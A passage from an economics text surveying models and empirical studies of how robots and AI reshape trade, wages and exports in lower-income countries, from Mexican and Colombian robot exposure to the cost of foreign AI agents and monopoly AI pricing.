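Lower export prices then reduce investment. Measured in machinery, a sewing machine in the poor region costs the same as before, but the clothes it makes are worth less. Some equipment no longer earns back its cost, so owners don't replace it when it wears out. In the model, if the region has too few robots to matter, a 10 percent fall in the price of clothing eventually reduces its capital stock by 15 percent and its clothing output by 5.5 percent. The region's income, measured in machinery, falls by 15 percent, compared with 10 percent from the lower price alone.

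The price of clothing falls for both regions, but the rich region also gains a lot from improvements in the robots it already uses, and makes more clothing than before. Alonso and colleagues compare this to reshoring, the return of production from low-wage countries. The poor region has too few robots to make up for the lower price. Since it makes only clothing, its total output falls permanently. This happens only when *σ* is large. When *σ* is 1, robots are as important to the poor region as to the rich one.

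The poor region loses relative to its own position before the robots improved, so the result does not contradict Samuelson's argument that trade is better than no trade. If the region closed its border, it would have to make its own machinery with a workforce that is 2 percent skilled.

Real countries have more ways to respond than the poor region in the model, because they make many goods and can move into those whose prices hold up. The model also leaves out the chance that cheap technology lets poor countries skip a stage of development, as mobile phones let many of them skip landlines. But it is too optimistic in leaving out learning by doing, a gap that Alonso and colleagues acknowledge. If a country in the model loses its clothing factories, it loses only their current output, whereas a real country would also lose experience that might have led to better industries.

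### If the machines replace office workers instead

The price of clothing falls because robots replace unskilled workers. Alonso and colleagues note in a footnote that the effect reverses if robots replace skilled workers. Machinery would then become cheaper relative to clothing, and the poor region's terms of trade would improve. The better software in the garment example had a similar effect, doubling what an hour of sewing could buy.

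Current AI fits the case in the footnote better than the main model. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, counts the tasks that a language model could help people do at least 50 percent faster. Across large and rich economies, these tasks make up an average of 52 percent of the work in IT services, 48 percent in finance and 45 percent in professional services such as law and accounting. These industries make up 20 to 40 percent of output in the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but only about 10 percent in Mexico, Turkey and Indonesia.

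The incentive to automate is also different for office work. In the two-skill version of the Alonso model, skilled workers earn 30 percent of income in both regions. They make up 30 percent of the workforce in the rich region and 2 percent in the poor one, and income per head is 15 times higher in the rich region, so a skilled worker earns the same in both. A machine that replaced skilled workers would then save as much money per worker in the poor region as in the rich one, and the reason for the widening gap between the regions would disappear. The exact equality is a product of the calibration, since accountants in low-income countries usually earn much less than American ones. But professional pay probably differs less between rich and poor countries than factory pay does, and to that extent AI for office work should spread more evenly than robots.

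A country that sells shirts or coffee and buys software, insurance and engineering should gain from AI that does office work. A country that sells bookkeeping or customer support to foreigners should lose, because AI pushes down the price of its exports. The benefit to garment exporters lasts only until robots can sew cheaply, which could happen sooner if AI does more of the engineering.

The reversal also weakens the usual advice to poor countries. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020) recommends that they invest in education so that robots make their workers more productive instead of replacing them. That works if machines take over unskilled jobs. If they take over graduates' jobs, a country could spend a lot training people for work whose price is falling. The paper's other recommendation, raising general productivity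 through better institutions and infrastructure, helps in either case.

### Machines that save labor and raw materials

Solving the full Alonso model requires a computer. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, get a similar result from a much simpler model and extend it to countries that depend on natural resources.

Their poor country has only its labor. Its people make simple parts, and rich countries combine those parts with capital to make consumer goods. Labor is all the poor country sells and consumer goods are all it buys, so its terms of trade are simply what an hour of its labor earns in consumer goods. World output is

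*Y = K^α · L^(1−α)*

and in competitive markets workers earn the share 1 − *α*. Automation means a small rise in *α*, as capital takes over some of the tasks that workers used to do. This raises output, because the world has plenty of capital and can now use it in more places, but it also reduces workers' share. What happens to pay depends on which effect is bigger.

Suppose capital earns 35 percent of income, and the world has twice the minimum capital per worker that makes the new machines worth using. If machines take over another 1 percent of tasks, output rises by 0.7 percent and workers' share of income falls from 65 to 64 percent, a 1.5 percent drop. Hourly wages therefore fall by almost 0.9 percent. Wages would rise only if capital per worker were more than about 4.7 times the minimum.

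A country that owns some capital recovers part of the loss as profit. With the same numbers, a country loses from automation if it has less than 44 percent of the world's average capital per worker and gains if it has more. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed its economy enough to be among the winners.

The same arithmetic applies to oil or copper. Suppose AI helps engineers design engines that burn less fuel or buildings that need less steel, so that skilled labor replaces some natural resources. World output rises, but the share that goes to resource owners falls. A country that depends on exporting the resource ends up poorer unless the resource was extremely scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of oil exporters that pay for food and other essentials with their oil income. This is a reason to doubt the previous section's suggestion that natural resources are the safest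 exports for a non-automated economy. In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce demand for energy and raw materials on balance, though they noted that data centers use a lot of electricity. Five years later, Filippucci and colleagues list the rising energy needs of AI hardware among the things that could hold the technology back.

Machines that replace workers benefit resource exporters, at least at first. Output grows, and the machines don't replace raw materials such as copper, so the price of copper rises. A country with both mines and garment factories could therefore gain overall from sewing robots, while its mine owners gain and its garment workers lose.

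These results hold for a fixed amount of capital. In the long run, higher profits lead people to build more capital, which makes workers scarcer relative to capital and raises their pay. If capital and labor are the only inputs and interest rates return to their old level, workers always end up better off than before the innovation, as they do in the simplest version of the Alonso model. If production also needs land or minerals, whose supply is fixed, the owners of these resources may collect all the gains and more, and workers can lose permanently. In the extreme case where machines are perfect substitutes for people, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources.

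Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensating people who lose from automation is harder between countries than within one. A government can tax those who gain and pay those who lose, because both live under the same tax law. When the gains arise in California and the losses in Cambodia, no institution has the power to do that, and voters in rich countries may not want one.

Technological progress doesn't have to replace labor. Korinek and Stiglitz give the examples of telescopes, thermometers and medical tests, which made human attention more valuable. But companies in rich countries decide which machines to develop, and they have no reason to consider how those machines affect wages in poor countries.

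### A model of AI use in 76 economies

*AI Meets Trade* replaces the two imaginary regions with 76 real economies and estimates how much AI will raise incomes over ten years. Filippucci and colleagues first estimated how much AI raises productivity in each industry of each country by multiplying three numbers: the gain on a task where people use AI, the share of the industry's tasks that AI can speed up, and the expected rise in the share of firms that use AI in their core business. They set the gain per task at 30 percent, based on the average of the most precise experiments.

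If AI can help with half the tasks in an industry, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent, over the decade. The estimates range from about 1 percent in farming to more than 10 percent in finance and IT services.

Filippucci and colleagues based their prediction of how quickly firms will adopt AI on how quickly older technologies spread. Ten years after a user-friendly version of each arrived, 23 percent of American firms used electricity and about 40 percent used computers and the internet, while 60 percent of people had mobile phones. The central scenario assumes AI will spread at the pace of computers and the internet.

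They then put these gains into a model of world trade that uses 2019 data on who buys what from whom. In the model, as AI lowers costs in an industry, that industry's prices fall at home and abroad, and workers and capital move between industries. They use it to calculate the change in real income per head, including the effect of changes in the terms of trade.

In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per head, depending on the country. Over ten years, that raises income by about 1 percent at the low end and about 10 percent at the high end. The United States, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Luxembourg are near the top because they specialize in services that AI can speed up. South Korea, Israel, Ireland and Sweden are also near the top because their firms are well placed to adopt it. Differences in adoption explain more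 of the gap between countries than differences in what they produce. If AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, gains are about 50 percent larger on average, and if it spreads as slowly as electricity did, they are about 40 percent smaller.

Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in the Latin American and Central and Eastern European members of the OECD. That share may be large partly because the total gain is small. In Mexico, only about 0.2 percent of firms use AI intensively in their core business, and Filippucci and colleagues expect 2 to 10 percent of firms in Mexico and Colombia to do so by 2034.

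Filippucci and colleagues simulated a case close to trade between automated and non-automated economies. They took each country in turn and assumed that it adopts no AI while every other country does. The country benefits from cheaper imports, but its export revenue falls because foreign firms that use AI sell the same products at lower prices. On balance, the country gains only moderately. Export revenue falls most for countries that sell services such as finance and IT.

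A non-adopting country therefore does better in the OECD study than the poor region does in the two-good version of the Alonso model, where output falls. The studies differ mainly in which work the machines do. Filippucci and colleagues considered AI that speeds up office work and deliberately left out robots, while Alonso and colleagues considered machines that replace unskilled workers, including those who make the poor region's only export. The OECD study also reports results only for OECD and G20 countries, none of which is as poor as the poor region in the Alonso model.

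Countries can also learn from the foreign firms they buy from. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that, if this learning is strong, productivity gains could triple in some Latin American countries and rise by 30 to 40 percent in several Central and Eastern European ones. They had to assume much stronger learning than earlier research on innovation found, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

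The adoption figures are the weakest part of the study. Few countries ask firms about AI in the same way, so Filippucci and colleagues estimated the rates for most of the 76 countries from data on internet access, skills and innovation. They estimated that 0.04 percent of Indian firms use AI intensively, while several surveys suggest that India's rate is about 50 percent above the American one, which would put it at 9.3 percent. Filippucci and colleagues ran the model with both figures. They also based their estimates of what AI can do on the language models of 2023. Today's models are far better, so AI may affect many more tasks than the study assumes.

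Filippucci and colleagues leave out several channels. AI could make trade cheaper, for example by translating contracts, or it could lead companies to bring production home. Governments could restrict trade in digital services. Most importantly for a country that rents its AI from abroad, they ignore the cost of producing AI and who owns it, and assume that competition between AI companies passes the gains on to users through low prices.

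This may not hold. Korinek and Stiglitz note that an AI system costs a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy, so a single company can serve a huge market, and they fear that a few "superstar countries" will collect the profits. Suppose AI saves an insurer in Bangkok 30 baht on every 100 baht of claims work. If several providers compete and the fee is 5 baht, the insurer and its customers keep 25. If one foreign company has no rivals, it can charge 25 baht and leave them 5, so most of the gain goes abroad.

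## What robots and AI have done to exports from lower-wage countries

The losses that the Alonso model predicts for a poor country and the small gains in the OECD simulation are both model results. Economists can also check what has happened to poorer countries that trade with rich ones, because rich countries have been installing industrial robots for more than thirty years.

This is hard to check because industries don't adopt robots at random. A manufacturer may buy robots because cheap imports are hurting it, in which case the imports would explain the robots, not the reverse. Most of the researchers below therefore use an instrumental variable, something that predicts where robots go but has no other connection to the trade being studied. They then count only the robot adoption it predicts.

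### Rich countries with more robots trade more

The broadest study, *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018), covers trade between 26 mostly rich OECD countries and 181 countries outside the OECD from 1995 to 2015. It matches this trade to the number of robots per hour worked in 16 industries. Its instrument multiplies the share of an industry's work that robots could do, the country's initial income per head, and the number of robots in the world, a proxy for how cheap robots have become. The instrument predicts that as robot prices fall, industries with a lot of welding in high-wage countries will adopt many robots and industries elsewhere will adopt few.

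"Robots, Tasks and Trade" found that 10 percent more robots in a rich country's industry raised its imports from poorer countries in the same industry by 6.1 percent and its exports to them by 11.8 percent. If the industry had imported and exported 100 million dollars' worth of goods each way, it would then import 106.1 million and export 111.8 million, giving the rich country a surplus of 5.7 million.

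The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Without the instrument, the same 10 percent is associated with only 1.5 percent more imports and 4.1 percent more exports. The result holds before and after the 2008 financial crisis, and it gets stronger when Artuc and his coauthors leave out cars, plastics and metals, the industries with the most robots. A later version, *Robots, tasks, and trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023), reports the same pattern.

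Imports of parts and components grew much more than imports of other goods. A firm with robots makes its product more cheaply, sells more of it and needs more parts, some of which come from poorer countries.

However, the method compares industries within the same pair of countries in the same year, so it cannot detect effects that all of a country's industries share. If robots in Germany lowered every wage in Vietnam or moved the exchange rate, for example, the comparison would not show it.

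### Fewer jobs in Mexico, lower pay in Colombia

American companies have long moved assembly work to Mexico, which is called offshoring. They ship parts to export factories called maquiladoras, whose workers assemble them and send the finished goods back. Reshoring means moving that work back to the United States.

*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber 2020) compares 1,805 local labor markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. A market's exposure to American robots depends on which export industries it had in 1990, how many robots the same industries later installed in the United States, and how much those American industries relied on Mexican goods. A town that assembled electronics was more exposed than one that grew maize. American firms might have bought robots because of conditions in Mexico, so Faber used robot purchases in nine European countries to predict American purchases.

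In a Mexican labor market with average exposure to US robots, the share of working-age people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less over the 25 years than it would have with no exposure. Across Mexico, that is about 270,000 fewer jobs, or slightly more than one for each of the 234,000 robots installed in the United States between 1993 and 2015. The losses all came after 2000, when robots had become more common, and fell mainly on machine operators with little schooling. Exposed places had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before the robots arrived.

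Between 2004 and 2014, Mexican exports per worker grew by about $8,200 on average, and Faber estimates that American robots also reduced this growth by about $1,600, or roughly 20 percent. This result is less robust than the one for jobs. It loses statistical significance if local markets are weighted equally regardless of population, or if the sample includes only the 251 markets that had maquiladoras in 1990, while the result for jobs holds in both cases. Slower export growth also doesn't necessarily mean that factories returned to the United States, because some may never have moved to Mexico.

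Other researchers disagree about the effect on Mexican jobs. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler found in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019) that one more American robot per thousand workers, about twice the increase between 2004 and 2014, lowers growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. They found no effect on overall employment. Ripani describes a rise in Mexican employment, alongside losses in Colombia and Brazil, in *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Inter-American Development Bank).

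Colombia provides a cleaner test because it had only 124 robots in 2016, so its own automation can't distort the results. Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, used social security records from 2011 to 2016 to compare workers in industries and places with different exposure to American robots. They estimated that each additional robot in the United States eliminated about one formal job in Colombia, and that the roughly 70,000 robots added in those years eliminated between 63,000 and 100,000. The effects were larger in places that had exported more to the United States. The data exclude informal work, which seems to have absorbed some of the shock.

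Five years later, three of the same economists reported milder effects in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025), which followed 2.9 million Colombian workers from 2009 to 2016. Workers in heavily exposed industries earned about 1.4 percent less over the period than workers in lightly exposed ones, but they were employed for just as many years. Workers who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the loss, while those who had to change industry or region lost the most.

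The two Colombian results may not conflict. The later study follows people who already had jobs, so it doesn't capture the jobs that firms never created for newcomers. It does show that exposed workers changed jobs less often, with fewer hirings and fewer departures.

The trade explanation is less convincing for Colombia. In the 2025 results, exports to the United States fell mainly in the primary sector, which includes farming and mining, where industrial robots are rare. The trade figures cover 2008 to 2013, when US oil production was booming and refiners there needed less foreign crude. Some of the fall in exports may therefore have nothing to do with robots.

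### How exports can rise while jobs disappear

A hypothetical South Korean company sells 1,000 washing machines a month. For each one, it buys $60 worth of parts from factories in Thailand and pays another Thai factory $40 to assemble the control panel. It then installs robots that do half of the panel assembly. Its costs fall, so it cuts its price and sells 30 percent more machines.

| Each month | Before the robots | After the robots |
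|---|---|---|
| Washing machines sold | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Thai exports of parts | $60,000 | $78,000 |
| Thai exports of assembly work | $40,000 | $26,000 |
| Total Thai exports | $100,000 | $104,000 |
| Thai jobs making parts | 20 | 26 |
| Thai jobs in assembly | 40 | 26 |
| Total Thai jobs | 60 | 52 |

The job figures assume that assembly employs one person for every $1,000 of monthly exports, and that parts production, which uses more machinery, employs one for every $3,000. Thailand exports 4 percent more but employs 13 percent fewer people, so trade figures alone would show a gain despite severe job losses in the assembly town.

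Thai exports rise only because the company sells many more machines. It now buys $80 of Thai goods and work per machine instead of $100, so it has to sell over 25 percent more machines before Thai exports exceed their old level. If people who want a washing machine already have one, sales won't grow that much.

Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023), in *North-South Trade*, studied the export records of firms in four Latin American countries. They found that a firm's exports to a country fall when robots spread in its own industry there, and rise when robots spread in the industries there that use its product as an input. The researchers think the net effect on Latin American exporters is positive.

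The studies also disagree partly because they cover different countries. The World Bank study's 181 poorer countries exclude Mexico, where the United States offshored most heavily, because Mexico joined the OECD in 1994. Faber notes that when Artuc and his coauthors looked at the United States alone, they no longer found that more robots went with more imports from developing countries.

### Spanish firms before and after their first robot

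The order in which a company automates and moves production abroad also matters. In *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, Stapleton and Webb (2021) studied an annual survey of about 1,800 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They used the wording of robot patents to identify which jobs robots were becoming able to do, then compared firms by how common those jobs had been in each firm's industry and region in 1981.

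After firms started using robots, they imported more from lower-income countries and opened more subsidiaries there. Stapleton and Webb estimate a roughly 13-fold increase in imports, but this is hard to take at face value. Some firms went from importing nothing to importing something, and the survey records only whether a firm has robots, so one robot arm counts the same as a fully automated plant. A simple before-and-after comparison within firms gives an increase of about 50 percent.

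Among firms that already imported a lot from lower-income countries, robots had no effect on the value of those imports. But the share of their imports from lower-income countries fell by 39 percentage points, apparently because they began buying more from rich countries. That drop is not statistically significant under a slightly stricter definition of importing a lot.

Stapleton and Webb explain the difference with fixed costs. Finding and managing a foreign supplier costs money up front, whatever the size of the order. A firm that saves money with robots and grows can then afford that cost, and it sends abroad some of the work its robots can't do. A firm that has already offshored its simple tasks has nobody at home doing them, so its robots replace workers in the other country. On this account, American manufacturers with plants in Mexico should cut Mexican jobs when they automate, and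 a mid-sized Spanish firm that has never bought from Morocco may start buying there.

The survey tracks individual firms, so it can miss what happens to their competitors. Firms without robots tend to buy a larger share of their imports from lower-income countries. If they lose customers to firms with robots, their foreign suppliers lose orders too.

### Hearing aids and a forecast that went wrong

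3D printers build an object in layers from a digital file, so in principle a customer could download a product instead of importing it. *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019) mentions a forecast that the technology could eliminate up to 40 percent of world trade by 2040. The paper tests the idea on hearing aids because in the mid-2000s that industry switched almost completely to 3D printing in fewer than 500 days. The switch cut production from nine steps to three.

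Trade in hearing aids grew, and after 2007 exports were 58 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, judging by exports of similar high-tech medical and optical products. The average price of a hearing aid imported into the United States fell by about a quarter, and the share of Americans over 70 with hearing loss who used one rose from 26 percent to 32 percent. Printing in bulk still took expensive equipment and skilled technicians, so production stayed in specialized factories, and hearing aids cost little to ship.

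In the paper's preferred comparison, exports from low-income countries fell by about two-thirds relative to similar products, while their imports more than doubled. The fall in exports is smaller and less certain when measured against other sets of products. Upper-middle-income countries roughly doubled their exports, and China, Mexico and Vietnam all gained market share.

Freund and her coauthors found faster trade growth in 35 other products that companies have begun to 3D print, but the effect shrinks as products get heavier and may reverse for bulky ones. The gains could also be temporary if printers become cheap enough for local producers or households, according to *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade*, UC San Diego's summary of the later journal version.

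Company announcements are no more reliable than forecasts. In 2017 Adidas was the standard example of reshoring. It had two largely robotic shoe factories, in Germany and the United States, that needed about 160 workers, compared with more than 1,000 at a typical Asian plant. In 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both. The 2020 Colombian study gives the example of Group Phoenix, a packaging company that moved 145 jobs from Colombia to Virginia in 2016. Virginia's governor credited a local hub for advanced manufacturing, so it's unclear how much robots contributed to the move.

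### Call centers and software

All of these studies concern goods. Robots don't write code or answer phones, but language models speed up this kind of office work, which India's software companies and the Philippines' call centers sell abroad.

A rise or fall in exports would not prove whether AI has harmed these industries. Mexican exports per worker grew by thousands of dollars in a decade when, by Faber's estimate, American robots were holding them back. A fall could result from a recession among American clients or a new tax on outsourcing. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to compare services that AI does well with services it does badly, sold by the same country to the same customers, before and after the tools arrived.

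That comparison is harder for services than for goods. Customs officers classify each shipment under a detailed product code, which let Freund and her coauthors pick out hearing aids. Services don't pass through customs, so statisticians rely on surveys and payment records with much broader categories. There is also no AI equivalent of the robot federation's count of machines by country and industry.

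Export revenue and jobs can also change by different amounts, depending on who runs the AI. Suppose a center in Manila has 100 agents who answer calls for an American airline, and AI can now handle 40 percent of the calls. If the airline installs the AI itself, it needs only 60 agents and pays the center 40 percent less, so Philippine exports fall. If the center installs it and keeps its contract at the old price, exports don't change, but 40 agents still lose their jobs and part of the revenue may go to a foreign AI provider.

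The Spanish pattern could appear in services too. A small American company that has never hired abroad might use AI to answer routine questions and spend the savings on a few people in Manila to handle the difficult ones. But if a bank moved its whole call center there fifteen years ago, any call center jobs it automates now would be in the Philippines.

### From some robots to nearly all work

The export gains in these studies depend on automation being incomplete. In the washing machine example, Thailand's exports grew because the Korean company still needed parts made by people in Thailand. If robots took over all the panel work, sales would have to grow by two-thirds to keep Thai exports at their old level. If robots in Korea could also make the parts more cheaply, the company would buy nothing from Thailand, however many washing machines it sold.

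The World Bank economists built the same limit into their simulations, assuming that robots can do at most half of the tasks in the industries that use them. As robots get cheaper, wages in the rich country first fall and then recover, because growing factories need more people for the tasks that robots can't do. People in the poorer country probably end up better off, thanks to lower prices and more orders for parts. In an economy where machines do nearly everything, few such tasks would be left to raise wages.

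Job losses don't extrapolate well either. Faber combines the Mexican estimate with an American one, in which each robot displaces six American workers, and assumes that four Mexican workers produce as much as one American. These figures imply that about 5 percent of American robots compete with workers in Mexico. If all 234,000 did, Mexico would lose about 5.6 million jobs instead of 270,000. Many robots do work that would never have gone to Mexico, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on which tasks robots take over, and those tasks can change quickly.

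Nearly all of this evidence also comes from comparing places or industries that automation affected a lot with others that it affected less. The damage stayed small partly because affected workers could find jobs where automation had less effect. Affected Colombian workers could avoid a pay cut by joining another firm in the same industry, and some displaced Mexican machine operators seem to have found work in shops and other services. If machines could do most exportable work, many of these alternatives would come under pressure at the same time. Comparisons between places or industries would then show little difference, even if wages were falling everywhere.

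The speed of automation may matter as much as its scale. Robots spread slowly enough that Faber detected no effect on Mexican jobs in the 1990s. The hearing aid industry, however, replaced its production method in less than a year and a half. Because AI is software, a call center's client can adopt it without building a factory.

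## Paying for AI services bought from abroad

Firms that export nothing can still buy AI services from abroad. Suppose a bookkeeping firm in Bangkok has ten employees and bills its Thai clients 200,000 baht a month. It lays off four bookkeepers, who each earned 15,000 baht a month, and pays a foreign company 40,000 baht a month for an AI agent, a program that carries out whole tasks by itself, such as matching invoices to payments. The firm saves 20,000 baht a month. Six people now serve as many clients as ten used to, so output per paid hour rises by two-thirds. But 40,000 baht a month now leaves Thailand, so the country gains only if the four former bookkeepers together earn more than that in other jobs.

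Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, works out what happens when many firms do this at once.

### Paying the foreign bill with tradable goods

The model has three kinds of business. Exporters and other makers of tradables sell at the world price. Local services, such as bookkeeping for domestic companies, sell only at home but can use foreign AI agents. The third kind, which includes personal care, needs human workers. Displaced workers can move into it, which lowers wages until they reach the reservation wage, the lowest hourly pay people will accept. After that, further displacement leaves people without paid work. Levy Yeyati sets this wage floor in terms of tradable goods, so a weaker currency can't push wages below it.

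If trade has to balance, the country's total spending *E* is

*E = (1 − μ_T) · Y_T / (γ_T + γ_N · μ_N)*

*Y_T* is the value of all the tradables the country makes, including those its own people buy. *γ_T* and *γ_N* are the shares of spending that go to tradables and local services. *μ_T* and *μ_N* are the shares of revenue that tradable and local-service firms pay to foreign AI suppliers. The formula follows because the country can pay foreigners only with tradables, so whatever goes to the AI suppliers is no longer available to households.

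Suppose an economy makes tradables worth 30 and spends 100, of which 30 goes to tradables, 40 to local services and 30 to work that only people do. In every industry, half of revenue goes to labor and half to the owners of premises and equipment. Wages are already at the floor. AI agents then take over a fifth of the tasks in local services, so a tenth of local-service revenue goes abroad. At the old level of spending, households would buy tradables worth 30 and the AI suppliers would be owed another 4, but the country makes only 30. Spending therefore has to fall to 30 / (0.30 + 0.40 × 0.10), or 88.2.

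| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tradable output | 30 | 30 |
| Household spending on tradables | 30 | 26.5 |
| Spending on local services | 40 | 35.3 |
| Part of that paid to foreign AI suppliers | 0 | 3.5 |
| Spending on work only people do | 30 | 26.5 |
| Total spending | 100 | 88.2 |
| Total wages | 50 | 42.4 |

A bill of 3.5 for AI services from abroad reduces spending by almost 12. Households give up tradables worth 3.5, and because they divide their money in fixed proportions, they cut back on everything else as well. Former bookkeepers, for example, stop going to the hairdresser, who then loses income too. Paid hours fall by 29 percent in local services and by 12 percent in the work that agents can't do. The size of the loss depends heavily on the fixed proportions, and it would be smaller if people gave up imported phones before haircuts.

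To keep spending at 100, the country would have to make about 13 percent more tradables. Otherwise, it would have to borrow about 4 a year from abroad.

The result also depends on the wage floor. If wages are still above the floor, they fall and everyone stays employed. Lower wages let exporters hire some of the displaced workers, and the country's output at constant prices rises. Levy Yeyati finds that the further wages start above the floor, the smaller the losses, which disappear in some simulations. It is hard to tell whether a country is near its floor, because people may be out of work for reasons unrelated to pay.

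### Why exporters can afford agents more easily

An exporter that buys AI agents also sends part of its revenue abroad. If both tradable and local-service firms in the example paid a tenth of their revenue to foreign suppliers, tradable output would have to grow by 26 percent to keep spending at 100. But an exporter whose costs fall can sell more at the world price, and those sales earn the foreign currency that pays for the agents. A local bookkeeping firm whose costs fall can sell only to the same Thai clients, whose budgets haven't grown.

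An exporter's gain depends on how the buyer and the supplier split the saving. In the model, the price of an agent is a weighted average of what people would charge for the same work and the supplier's cost. If people would charge 100 and the supplier's cost is 10, the price is 55 when the supplier has half the bargaining power and 23.5 when its share is 0.15.

Levy Yeyati applied the model to Brazil's national accounts for 2014, before generative AI. If the supplier's share is above about 0.15, further use of agents in local services lowers the country's value added at constant prices, however little the agents cost to run. This is because a supplier with that share charges at least 15 percent of the human cost, and Brazil gains only if agents in local services are cheaper than that. For tradables, the threshold is about 0.66, because agents there only have to be about a third cheaper than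 people. In Mexico, the thresholds are 0.17 for local services and 0.45 for tradables.

Below these thresholds, the outcome depends on the price of agents. Suppose agents do half the tasks in both tradables and local services. Levy Yeyati's equations, solved for this case, imply that Brazil would need 75 percent more tradable output to keep its income, and that agents would have to cost less than about 45 percent as much as people for output to rise that much. Mexico would need only 35 percent more, but its agents would have to cost less than about 10 percent as much as people, because in the Mexican accounts tradable output responds weakly to lower costs.

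The weak response may be an artifact of one assumption. Levy Yeyati treats all non-labor income as a return on equipment that can't expand, and Mexican tradable firms report a lot of such income. He therefore also tried three supply responses that other economists had measured in American factories. With the middle one, Mexico's break-even price rises from 10 to about 58 percent of the human cost, so this doubtful assumption can determine whether Mexico gains.

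Levy Yeyati could not observe the share of tasks that firms have handed to agents, what the agents cost suppliers, or how suppliers and buyers split the saving. He varied all three in his model, so its thresholds don't show where Brazil or Mexico stands today. Published prices don't supply these figures. The 280-fold fall in the cost of GPT-3.5-level output was measured per word processed, but a company cares about the price of a finished set of accounts, including the time people spend checking it.

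Exporters can also lose their advantage if AI makes their products cheaper worldwide. Once wages are at the floor, a 1 percent fall in export prices lowers national income by about 2.4 percent with the Brazilian figures and 1.3 percent with the Mexican ones. A country that mainly exports call-center work could be paying for foreign AI agents while such agents also lower the price of its exports.

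### Consuming more on a smaller income

Cheap agents also lower the price of local services, so people may be able to buy more with less income. The table continues the example in which a tenth of local-service revenue goes abroad. The income loss is the same in every row because the model assumes that firms buy proportionally more agent work when agents get cheaper, so their total bill for agents doesn't change.

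| Price of agents relative to people | Change in income | Change in consumption | Change in tradable output needed to keep consumption steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | −12% | −5% | +9% |
| 13 percent | −12% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 percent | −12% | +4% | −6% |

Consumption falls by less than income even in the first row, partly because landlords and other local business owners accept lower prices when customers have less to spend.

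These are averages, and somebody who has lost all their paid work gains nothing from cheaper bookkeeping unless the government shares the benefit. Sharing it gets harder as the country's income falls. Support payments that cost 10 take up 10 percent of income before the agents arrive and 11.3 percent afterward, even if nobody new qualifies. If the payments go to people without work, the total cost also rises as more people qualify.

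### When displaced workers take informal jobs

In much of Latin America, people who lose a formal job sell food on the street or do odd jobs. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) modeled an economy in which half the workforce is informal. Formal firms make tradables with equipment, workers and imported AI, while informal firms use only labor and sell domestically. Workers move freely between the two kinds of firm, so both pay the same wage and nobody is unemployed.

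They simulated a 1 percent fall in the international price of AI. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. A similar elasticity determined how far cheaper robots widened the gap in the Alonso model. With an elasticity of 1.5, formal employment falls slightly and informal employment grows. With an elasticity of 0.8, AI makes formal workers more productive, and both kinds of employment grow. Wages rise in both cases, but more than three times as much at 0.8.

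Formal employment starts to fall only when the elasticity exceeds about 1.35. In a simpler calculation the turning point would be 1, but cheaper AI also leads formal firms to expand and buy more equipment, which creates jobs. No one has measured this elasticity for AI in Latin America, and Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider values on both sides of the turning point plausible.

The country's foreign debt falls in both simulations of the informality model, whereas Levy Yeyati finds losses. Those losses come from agents in local services and a wage floor, and the informality model has neither. Only its tradable firms use AI, and they can earn the foreign currency to pay for it. Its wages can also fall as far as necessary.

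The reason firms adopt AI matters too. If managers decide to use more of it without any fall in its price, formal employment drops sharply in the high-elasticity case and foreign debt grows, because firms import more AI without the savings from a lower price.

### What a supplier with no rivals can charge

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) studies a foreign company that is the only seller of AI. The company can charge each customer firm a fee per unit of work and a fixed fee for access. The main model leaves out exports. AI replaces unskilled workers in one industry, and the displaced workers crowd into the other, where their pay falls.

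The seller can raise its fees until firms would rather go back to hiring people. The highest usage fee *p* that firms will accept is

*p = c · (F / (F + A))^(1/(k − 1)) − s*

where *c* is the cost of making a unit of the product without AI, *F* is the firm's other fixed costs, *A* is the access fee, *s* is the cost of the skilled labor that the firm still needs when it uses AI, and *k* measures how readily customers switch between firms. If *c* is 10, *F* is 100, *s* is 2 and *k* is 3, the seller can charge a usage fee of 8 with no access fee, or a usage fee of 6 with an access fee of about 56.

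Capping the usage fee at 6 would therefore encourage the seller to charge an access fee of 56. Firms would be no better off, and customers would have less choice, because higher fixed costs would leave room for about 36 percent fewer firms at the same total spending. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators have to limit both fees, but they warn that overly strict limits could weaken the incentive to develop better AI.

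Higher AI prices don't necessarily help the workers whom AI replaced. If the usage fee in this example rises from 4 to 7, with no access fee, it is still below 8, so no firm rehires anyone, although economists usually expect a more expensive machine to make its human competitors more attractive. The cost of each unit rises from 6 to 9, and displaced workers pay more for the product as well as earning less. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm." This harm is less certain if the industry that takes in the displaced workers can't easily substitute them for skilled ones.

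As more firms adopt AI, displaced workers become cheaper to hire. This gives each firm a better alternative to AI, which holds down the fees for AI services. When workers lose their skills, that alternative gets worse and the fees are pushed up.

### Renewing the contract after the skills are gone

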